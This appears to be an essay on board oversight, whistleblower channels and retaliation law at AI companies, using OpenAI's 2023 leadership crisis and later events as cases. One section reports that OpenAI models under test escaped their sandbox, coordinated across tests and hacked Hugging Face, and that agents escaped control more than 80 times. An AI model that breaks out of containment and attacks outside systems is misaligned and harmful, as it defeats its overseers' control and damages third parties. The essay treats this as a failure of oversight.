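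Two rulings in 2023 applied the duty to sexual harassment at McDonald's. David Fairhurst ran the company's HR department from 2015 until it fired him in 2019. Shareholders alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread harassment and had harassed employees himself. In January, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, usually within their own area of the business, and he let the claim against Fairhurst go forward. An officer who sees a serious red flag must deal with it or report it upwards. Laster also held that an officer who harasses staff is disloyal to the company.

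In March, Laster dismissed the claim against the directors. He accepted that harassment could be a red flag and that the directors had seen enough warning signs, including strikes by workers and complaints to a federal agency. But they had responded, with the company hiring consultants, rewriting its policies and introducing new training. The directors did not have to show that these measures worked, because the question was whether they had acted in bad faith. The claim against Fairhurst then failed for a procedural reason. Because the directors faced no serious risk of liability, they could decide for themselves whether McDonald's should sue him.

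The January ruling may be more useful to staff at an AI company than the March one, because it means that a head of HR or security who deliberately does nothing about a grave warning may be breaking a duty to the company, even if no director hears of it. The March ruling requires little of directors. They must not knowingly ignore a red flag, but they can respond to it badly without breaching their duty.

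OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also require its directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. This should affect how they weigh safety concerns that reach them.

### When an employee approaches one director

Suppose the researcher who wants longer tests sits beside an independent director at a company dinner eight days before the release and asks whether she can tell him something in confidence. The law gives him little guidance, but a careful director would do roughly the following.

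1. Listen, but tell her first that he cannot promise secrecy, because he may have to act on what he hears. He can promise to give her name only to people who need it. If she is afraid for her job, he should suggest that she see her own lawyer.
2. Write a note the same evening. It should separate what she saw from what others told her, and record where the evidence is, whom she has already told and when the release is due. He should not ask her to send him documents from her private account, which could get her into trouble.
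3. Check his own conflicts. If his investment fund is counting on the launch, or the head of research is an old friend, he should pass the note to another independent director and leave the judgement to others.
4. Tell the right committee the next morning. A safety concern belongs with the safety committee, and suspected fraud with the audit committee. A harassment complaint against a senior executive may need a special committee, made up of directors with no stake in the matter. The release date should be in his first sentence.
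5. Have the committee secure the evidence. It can order the company to preserve the test records of several recent models, so that the order does not point to her team. If the company's chief lawyer is involved in the dispute, an outside firm should give the instruction.
6. Protect her identity. The committee can ask executives which version of the model they tested, and for how long, without saying why it wants to know. Her name should stay out of emails and minutes.
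7. Go back to her. Within a few days she should know that the committee has her report, and later as much of the outcome as it can share. The item should stay on the committee's agenda until the committee votes to close it.

His job would be to make sure that somebody independent investigated. He should not start interviewing her colleagues. If the person beside him were the engineer whose team lead commented on her body, he would have even more reason to leave the questions to a trained investigator, because an amateur's interview could influence the witnesses.

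Passing the report to a committee may also help the employee legally. Illinois's general whistleblower law covers reports to a single board member. In California, the recipient must have authority over the employee, and a company could argue that one director has none because directors act as a body. A formal report to a committee or through the company's official channel is harder to dispute.

### Going around the chair or the chief executive

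A director who receives a report would normally tell the board's chair the same day and the chief executive soon afterwards. He should bypass either of them if the report accuses that person or someone close to them, if that person has already received the warning and suppressed it, or if telling them would put evidence or the source at risk. At Anthropic, whose chair and chief executive are siblings, he should take a report about either of them to the lead independent director.

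The case is harder when the chief executive has done nothing wrong but badly wants the launch. He is entitled to explain his decision, and he may know something the researcher does not. The director can let him answer, provided that a committee receives the researcher's concern first and in her own words. If the committee receives only the executive's summary, it will hear both her objection and the rebuttal from the person who disagrees with her.

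A director has good reasons not to act alone. He has heard only one side, he cannot order an investigation by himself, and a private inquiry may warn the accused. If staff find that a director will reopen decisions for them, they will bring him every argument they lose, and managers will stop trusting the process. Other directors may feel ambushed and defend the chief executive out of irritation with their colleague. Directors are also normally entitled to the same information, so withholding it from some of them needs a specific reason, such as a conflict of interest. In 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist secretly gave its independent directors a memo about Altman because he feared what Altman would do if he learned of it.

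These objections apply to secrecy and improvisation, and they do not excuse doing nothing. The director can meet most of them by bringing in a second independent director and an outside lawyer on the first day. If a danger to life is hours away and he cannot reach anyone to consult, he should call the person who can stop the launch, even if that person is the chief executive, and explain himself to the board afterwards.

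### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control highly capable AI. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. In a June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he first showed the memo to colleagues and a few senior people, then, after a serious security incident, sent it to some board members, who pressed executives about security. Within days, he said, he learned that the executives were unhappy, and HR gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

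OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and The Information reported at the time that it was for an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner agrees that he shared a document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers. He says that he removed anything sensitive first and that colleagues often asked outsiders for comments in this way. He also says OpenAI told him that he would have received a warning instead of being fired if not for the security memo.

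An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated his concerns and that they had not led to his departure. She disputed his description of the company's security. Asked about a 2023 break-in by a hacker, she said OpenAI had dealt with it and told the board about it before he joined.

Both sides agree that he raised the concerns and sent a document to outsiders, but they disagree about why he lost his job. Only OpenAI's files could show which account is right, and the HR warning would be the most useful of them. If HR criticised him for contacting directors, the warning would support his account, and it would also have discouraged every colleague who heard about it from contacting the board. OpenAI's account would look stronger if the warning concerned how he handled confidential material.

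The memo seems to have succeeded in informing directors, since by his account they questioned executives about it almost at once, but it did much less to protect him. His name could hardly stay secret after he had shown the memo to senior staff. Still, the directors could have told executives in writing that any employee may contact the board, and asked to review any discipline against him before it took effect. Such a promise needs to come from a committee, because most of the 2023 board had left by April 2024 and an assurance from one director could have lapsed when that director left.

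### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and, without human instruction, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Months earlier, two employees had emailed "top executives" to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a republished New York Times investigation. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

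Other people at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem as it developed. The table combines that newspaper's account with OpenAI's findings, as reported by Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, and by Not For Private Gain.

| When (2026) | What staff noticed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Months before the breach | Too little monitoring of tests | Executives put the schedule first |
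| May | AI agents in separate tests were exchanging messages | The team did not grasp what this meant |
| Late May | Models had reached the open internet | Testing went on in June |
| June 27 | Suspicious activity came from a hacking test | Responders advised that it need not stop |
| July 4 | Agents had crashed an internal server | OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7 |

Sabin (2026) concluded in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The company conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The pattern was harder to see at the time because the team that saw the messages in May did not have the employees' emails, and the responders on June 27 may not have known about the messages or the emails.

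Published evidence neither shows nor rules out that any of these warnings reached the board before the breach. The newspaper did not name the executives who received the emails. If Altman was one of them, one director knew about the warnings, but he would have known as the chief executive whose schedule was in question. OpenAI employees told the newspaper that he was not closely involved in security, and that president Greg Brockman and security chief Dane Stuckey made many of the daily decisions. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier escapes. Directors clearly became involved later, since OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review of the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

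Members of Congress have also questioned OpenAI. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a second letter, in which 20 House Democrats said that OpenAI's August 31 letter to members of Congress did not mention the employees' warnings. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told The New York Times that the company takes all such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

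The choice of channel may have mattered. If SB 53 covered the two employees and they had reported in the spring through the anonymous channel it requires, a quarterly summary should have reached the board by about the time of the breach. An email to an executive may not count as a report under that process. Staff should not have to know this, and an executive who receives such an email could log it for them.

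It is less certain that the directors would have stopped the test. Kolter testified in a lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and that its questions had delayed others, but those decisions were about releases. The committee also has the right to approve the company's safety and security actions, but OpenAI has not published the exact scope of that right, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers an internal test. A rule requiring every escape from a test environment to be reported to the committee within a day would at least have given Kolter the news in May, with more than a month to ask questions.

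If the warnings did stop with the executives, the directors would be fairly safe from a *Caremark* claim. They had a safety committee, so a shareholder could not easily argue that they had no oversight system, and the directors could not consciously ignore a warning they never received. The shareholder would do better to argue, as in *Marchand*, that the system did not cover the company's most serious risk. Under the *McDonald's* ruling on officers, the shareholder could instead bring a claim against whoever read the emails, but would still have to prove bad faith, and choosing a tight schedule does not prove it.

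California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on November 16, 2026. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly built and tested dangerous models without adequate ones, which he calls a public nuisance. He also alleges in the suit that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Bonta blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

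Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed escapes.

California is suing OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, along with 100 placeholders for parties it may identify later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. No court has ruled on the allegations. The case does not depend on the directors' duty of oversight, but it may force OpenAI to produce the emails and the committee's minutes, which would show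 who knew what. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and a board that received proper summaries would have seen that number growing.

Staff concerns have since stopped a model's release. In late September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its researchers had raised. By then the company had to explain an attack on another business, which gave executives much more reason to listen.

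### Pressure from many employees at once

Employees can also act together. In May 2026, OpenAI staff pressed Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, about the company's links to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation. Brockman and his wife had given it $25 million. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the company published a statement on June 1 distancing itself from the fund. Brockman later told staff that the couple had no plans to give more and that the fund had become "so much of a distraction for people here", in a message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*.

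Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the staff with Brockman's reversal. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who had campaigned against the fund, credited political pressure. Brockman's words are consistent with both explanations, since he also complained that the fund kept reflecting on the company.

This dispute was about political donations, with no investigation and no visible role for the board, so it offers little evidence of how OpenAI would treat a misconduct report. But it suggests why a group can succeed where two employees with a worrying email did not. Executives can ignore two people, but they cannot easily replace several hundred researchers whom competitors want to hire, and a group is harder to punish than one person.

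The number of people who support an allegation is a poor guide to whether it is true. Hundreds of people may sign a letter about a policy they can all see, but an engineer may be the only witness to what her team lead said. If he is popular, collective pressure could work against her. A group may also appeal to someone other than the board. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development if necessary, and was not addressed to any company's board. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories.

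Directors can make collective concerns easier to handle by letting staff put questions to a committee once or twice a year without executives present. A group could then raise a shared safety concern with people who have the authority to act on it before anyone felt the need to go to the press. Individual allegations should still go to an investigator, however many colleagues support them.

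## When the accused is the chief executive: OpenAI from 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, after two of his most senior colleagues accused him of dishonesty. Four days later it agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. The other three were independent, meaning they did not work for OpenAI or hold shares in it: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a business, so Microsoft and the other investors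 had no vote on who sat on the board.

### How the evidence came out

Most of the detail comes from a lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable mission. Elon Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had abandoned that mission. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce documents about Altman's dismissal, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). Altman's accusers and the directors who had removed him then testified.

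After a three-week trial, the jury found on May 18, 2026, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), and no court has decided whether Altman misled his directors. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested* reported that the case was heading to a higher court.

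Several witnesses also had something at stake. Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer in 2023, now runs a competitor. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the dispute they were describing.

### What Sutskever and Murati told the directors

Toner testified that one starting point was a conversation in which Sutskever confided some of his worries about Altman (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", 97.9 WEVE reported from the trial. He had waited because removing him was not feasible while most directors were on friendly terms with Altman, but then several of them left the board.

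The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo and sent it to the three directors using a form of disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the board a separate memo criticising Brockman.

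Sutskever confirmed under oath that his memo was 52 pages long. NDTV's *Pattern Of Lying*, which summarises an April 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker, describes more than 70 pages of HR documents, Slack messages and phone images. The larger figure may include the Brockman memo or other attachments.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, who had already criticised Altman directly. The memo included her written review of him and a section alleging "subtle retaliation" for her feedback. According to the memo, Diane Yoon, the head of HR, attended some of their meetings. If that is accurate, HR knew about at least part of the dispute before the directors did, but Yoon worked for Altman, so she could hardly have investigated him.

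Some of the evidence was first-hand. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) describes the recording of her testimony. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and a fellow researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

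Other parts of the memo were much weaker. It repeated a claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to lead, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check with Lightcap, or with Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose advice Altman had allegedly misreported. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. He also did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone to the safety board. The memo suggested that directors talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know of any director who did.

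He told her that he had not since learned any facts that changed his view of what happened, but that he had learned how much first-hand knowledge matters. He called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

The independent directors had some evidence of their own. NDTV reports that Altman told the board a safety panel had approved certain features of GPT-4, and that Toner checked and found the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. He also reportedly did not tell directors that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before a safety review was complete. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has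 four children with him, so her account should be read with some caution, though the launch date and board emails are easy to check.

An outside lawyer could have tested the most important claims in two or three weeks. The safety board's records would have shown what it had reviewed. Kwon could have said what advice he had given, and Lightcap what he knew about Y Combinator. A director could have asked for the release records of several models as ordinary oversight, without mentioning Altman. But Kwon and Lightcap reported to Altman, and either might have told him about the inquiry.

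### Keeping it from Altman

Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". That fear could justify withholding the memo while somebody secured the evidence, but the directors never let Altman respond to it before they decided.

The board could have put Altman on paid leave instead of dismissing him. On the first day, the directors would have told him the main allegations, appointed an acting chief executive, had the company preserve his messages, and announced that a law firm would report within, say, six weeks. Staff would then have had to accept only that the allegations deserved an answer. Leave would have carried risks too, since Altman could have spent those weeks rallying employees and investors, witnesses would have known that he might return, and the suspension of a famous chief executive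 is hard to keep quiet. Still, a suspension would have been easier to reverse than a dismissal, because the directors could have lifted it without admitting that they had been wrong.

The directors also had obvious conflicts of interest. Sutskever was the main accuser, a party to one of the disputes in the memo, and one of the directors who would vote. He could hardly stand aside, because the three independent directors held only half of the six seats.

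Toner's position was awkward too. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. Her vote is easier to attack because Altman had talked about removing her. Those talks also help explain why the board hurried, since the majority against Altman would have disappeared if she had left first.

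### The vote and the explanation

On November 16 the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. The next day, OpenAI (2023) announced that a "deliberative review process" had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Brockman lost his position as board chair. He was supposed to stay on as an employee but quit the same day.

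Murati testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and was sometimes deceptive, but that she wanted him to remain chief executive, and she pressed directors for a fuller justification. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports that she privately supported the decision at first while also talking to Altman about a return. People can hold both views of a difficult boss, but the board made Murati, who had supplied much of its evidence, interim chief executive, apparently without first settling whether she agreed with Altman's removal or would defend it to the staff.

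Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company first wanted to know whether there had been fraud, financial misconduct, a security risk or an ethical violation, according to The American Bazaar. The Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI* reported that he told the jury he never received "a specific answer".

The directors had reasons to say little. A detailed accusation might have led Altman to sue for defamation, and almost any example would have identified Murati or Sutskever as its source. These are good reasons to keep a 52-page memo private, but they don't explain why the board could not describe one incident that Toner had checked herself, such as the GPT-4 approvals. The board could also have asked Murati and Sutskever beforehand which examples they would support in public. If both had refused, the directors would have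 learned before the vote how little they could explain.

### Five days in November

| Date (2023) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Friday, November 17 | The board announces Altman's removal, and Brockman resigns |
| Saturday and Sunday | Executives press the directors for reasons. The board discusses a merger with Anthropic. Emmett Shear replaces Murati as interim chief executive |
| Monday, November 20 | Microsoft offers to hire Altman and his colleagues. Most of the staff threaten to follow him |
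| Tuesday, November 21 | The board agrees to rehire Altman |
| Wednesday, November 29 | Altman formally returns under a new board |

Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but more than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

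The signatures are weaker evidence of trust in Altman than they look. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would care even less about safety, according to a report carried by SarkariForms. Sutskever said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Each person who signed for that reason made the company's collapse more likely, which gave the next person more reason to sign.

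The directors, meanwhile, seemed to be considering a merger with Anthropic, which the staff would have liked even less. Sutskever recalled a call with Anthropic's leaders that weekend, though he did not know which side had approached the other. Under the proposal, Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it and remembered Toner as the most supportive director. The talks ended quickly over practical obstacles that Anthropic had raised.

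Sutskever also recalled executives warning the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying that this could be consistent with its mission. Her answer is a defensible reading of a non-profit's purpose, because a charity set up to make AI safe should close a subsidiary that makes it more dangerous. But if the staff had gone to Microsoft, the same people would have built the same systems with no non-profit board above them. Sutskever thought that in that case OpenAI's destruction would "definitely" not have been consistent with its mission.

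Financial pressure also favored Altman's return. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, delayed a large investment and suggested it would go ahead only if he came back, NDTV reports. The deal, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, would have let employees sell some of their shares, so the dismissal threatened their finances as well as their jobs.

### The WilmerHale review

The departing directors wanted the allegations investigated, and the new board agreed to an independent review. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director remaining from the old board. Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, interviewed several law firms, and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, as Altman and Taylor told staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Leaving D'Angelo off the committee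 was sensible, since he had voted for the decision under review.

The way Taylor and Summers were chosen is less reassuring. During the crisis Altman sent Nadella a proposed line-up, which NDTV quotes from the New Yorker, of "Bret, Larry Summers, Adam as the board", with Altman as chief executive and Taylor handling the investigation. The proposal was adopted almost exactly. This does not show that Taylor or Summers favoured Altman, and D'Angelo and the departing directors also had to accept them. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence. But an accused person should not suggest who investigates him, and staff who learn that he did may not trust even an honest result.

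WilmerHale worked on the case from December 8, 2023 until March 2024. According to the summary OpenAI published on March 8, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. It found that the old board had stated its reasons honestly and acted within its "broad discretion". But the board had acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined it as a director.

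OpenAI's summary listed no allegations and did not disclose whether WilmerHale had substantiated any. The finding that removal was not mandatory is compatible with quite serious faults, because a board can be free to dismiss someone even when it is not obliged to. WilmerHale attributed the events to a "breakdown in trust", which describes a relationship but does not show whether the investigators believed the complaints.

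WilmerHale concluded that the board's decision to remove Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. Yet two of the clearest accusations in the testimony, Murati's about GPT-4 Turbo and Toner's about GPT-4, were about safety reviews. The finding and the accusations may both be true, since the directors may have thought the models were safe enough but objected to what Altman told people about them. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board could not accept a false claim that a safety review was unnecessary, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove the facts, and Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000.

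It is unclear whether a written report exists. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), describing Taylor's call with journalists, says that the lawyers "submitted their report", but OpenAI's own statement mentions only that WilmerHale briefed the special committee several times. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* that publishing the findings of an internal investigation is generally not in a company's interest. In the Musk case, Musk's lawyers objected that OpenAI was disclosing privileged material selectively, and the judge partly granted their request to keep the review out of the trial.

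The investigation's timing may have mattered more than its format. Altman was chief executive again throughout, so employees who gave evidence against him were testifying against their current boss. *An OA update*, a forum comment from the time, passed on hearsay that the investigators offered no confidentiality and looked only at the dismissal. OpenAI's account does not address the confidentiality claim, but it contradicts the claim about scope, saying that WilmerHale also examined other issues the firm had identified itself. Keeping Altman off the board until the investigation ended was a partial safeguard. The board could also have had witnesses deal only with the law firm, and published a short finding on each main allegation with the names removed.

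Along with the findings, OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and new board committees. The hotline filled a gap for junior staff, but it would not have solved the problem of 2023, when Murati and Sutskever could easily reach directors, who then had trouble checking what they were told. Questions about Altman's conflicts of interest have continued. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him in May 2026 about whether he had used OpenAI to raise the value of companies in which he holds a stake, and asked for a briefing on the audit committee that reviews such conflicts.

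### Older complaints and Altman's reply

Farrow and Marantz drew on more than 100 interviews for their New Yorker investigation of Sam Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Nolan's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025) had already reported, from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, that Amodei and his sister Daniela called Altman's tactics "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". The Amodeis now run Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

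The New Yorker also reported two earlier episodes, which NDTV summarises. At Loopt, the location-sharing start-up that Altman founded, senior staff twice asked the board to fire him over his management and lack of transparency. At Y Combinator, partners complained to its co-founder Paul Graham, who told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time". Graham has publicly denied that Y Combinator fired Altman. He says it asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and Altman chose OpenAI.

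Similar complaints from three workplaces deserve more weight than three from one, provided the complainants had not influenced each other. The Loopt staff could not have known of the later disputes. In 2023 the board could have phoned them and Graham, as any company might when checking references for a senior hire. Instead it had a version of the Y Combinator story that had passed through two people and may have been wrong on the main point, whether Altman was pushed out. The old complaints can't establish what Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo, but they were a good reason for the directors to investigate the new ones seriously.

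Altman replied to the article in a blog post, according to AI Directory. At the trial a month later, he said under oath that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury. OpenAI's formal position, which its board took in March 2024, is still that he is the right person to lead the company.

### The case for the directors and the case against them

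The directors did not need to prove fraud to remove Altman. A part-time board depends on the chief executive for nearly all its information, and this one was supposed to put a mission ahead of profit in a field where, as McCauley testified, the stakes were about to get much higher. She said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". If they could not trust him, they could not do their job while he stayed, however any single incident was explained. Two of his closest colleagues had independently lost confidence in parts of his conduct, and Toner herself had caught what looked like a false statement. Directors also have a duty not to ignore warning signs. WilmerHale, working for a board that had taken Altman back, still accepted that the previous board had given its real reasons and stayed within its powers.

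The directors' secrecy also looks more reasonable in hindsight. Once Altman learned of his removal, he regained his job in less than a week. NDTV reports that during the crisis he told Murati that people on his side were "going all out" to find damaging information about her and his other opponents. In a slow inquiry, investigators would have had to question people whose careers depended on him.

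Nothing in the known evidence required the board to dismiss Altman that week. The directors were not trying to stop an imminent release, and Sutskever had already waited a year. The memo relied largely on one source, nobody on the board seems to have interviewed the witnesses it named, and Altman did not see it. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. If Altman had been a junior engineer, most people who sympathised with the directors would have called this an unfair dismissal.

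Acting in haste also defeated the directors' own aims. They ended with less oversight of Altman than they had started with, and they exposed the two executives who had trusted them. Sutskever left the board that month and the company the following May.

On balance, the directors had ample grounds for an investigation and probably for a suspension. Whether they had grounds for dismissal depends on facts that they did not check and that OpenAI has not published. Another two weeks of work would have made the decision fairer and easier to explain. The decision might still not have survived, because better evidence would not have changed what the staff and investors stood to lose.

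### Why the power to dismiss him was not enough

The four votes were legally sufficient, and they gave the directors control over the charity, the company's formal decisions and the title of chief executive. But most of OpenAI's value lay in several hundred employees who were free to leave, and in money and computing power that other companies supplied.

Employees who threaten to leave normally find it hard to follow through, because each would have to find a new job and might be the only one to go. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI (Fortune, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, 2024), removed both obstacles because it could offer the whole team jobs together, under the same leader, with the computers they needed. Nadella testified that he worried the staff would "leave en masse", which would have hurt Microsoft too (The American Bazaar). Microsoft never used his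 fallback plan, but its existence meant that the board could no longer expect the staff to give way first.

The directors had little goodwill among employees. Even Sutskever, a fellow director, had dealt with Toner and McCauley "not too frequently" in 2023, and most employees can hardly have known them. Yet the directors were asking employees to give up a leader they saw every week, and perhaps a large sum of money, without telling them what he had done.

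The directors could have prepared for some of this. They could have chosen an interim chief executive who knew and accepted their reasons, shown Nadella one well-documented example in confidence before the announcement, and told staff at once that their share sale would go ahead if the board had any say in it. None of these steps required more votes. Thrive might still have withdrawn, and Nadella might have warned Altman, so a board in this position has to judge whom it can tell and how far in advance.

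Only the directors had the formal power to reinstate Altman, so they won some concessions in the negotiations. They kept D'Angelo on the board, kept Altman off it for more than three months, and obtained the review, but they got no promise that its findings would be published.

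## Protecting the person who reported

Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati could take their evidence about Sam Altman straight to OpenAI's directors, and both went on to found companies. Most people who report a problem have neither that access nor those prospects. The law protects them mainly by letting them sue after their employer has punished them. They then have to show that the punishment was connected to the report, even though the employer holds most of the evidence.

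### How an employee proves retaliation

Suppose the researcher's company promised in its safety framework to run a test for biological-weapons risks, and she emails her manager that the team skipped it. Four weeks later, the company fires her for sending test results to her private account. A California court would analyze her claim in steps.

1. She must have made a protected report. Skipping a promised test may break SB 53, and her manager has authority over her, so this email probably qualifies.
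2. The employer must have known about it. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code also covers an employer that only believes an employee has reported something, or may do so. A company that guesses wrong about who sent an anonymous report can therefore still be liable.
3. The employer must have harmed her. Dismissal counts, and so can a demotion, a pay cut or the loss of a project. A manager who stops saying good morning has probably not broken the law.
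4. The report must have been a contributing factor in the decision. She has to show that this is more likely than not, but the report need not have been the main reason.
5. The employer can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway, for legitimate reasons unconnected with the report. It needs "clear and convincing" evidence, meaning that the court must find its account highly probable.

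The last two steps come from section 1102.6, and SB 53 repeats them for the safety staff it covers. They are unusually favourable to employees. Under an older test, which many American courts still use, an employer only has to state a lawful reason, and the employee must then prove the reason is false.

The California Supreme Court rejected that older test for these claims in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this twice, anonymously, to the company's ethics hotline. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. It later dismissed Lawson for poor sales. The court held that Lawson did not have to prove the poor sales were a pretext. Even if they were a real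 reason for his dismissal, he could win if his reports had also contributed to it and PPG could not show it would have dismissed him without them.

Section 98.6, which also covers reports protected by section 1102.5, creates a presumption of retaliation if the employer punishes an employee within 90 days of the report. The employer then has to rebut that presumption.

Someone who complains of harassment has a harder case under federal law. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that Title VII requires proof that the employer would not have acted against the employee without the complaint. The engineer whose team lead commented on her body would have an easier case under California's harassment law, which requires her to show that her complaint was a substantial reason for what happened to her. If the accountant's company were publicly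 listed, he could use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which has nearly the same two-step test as section 1102.6.

### Testing the reason a company gives

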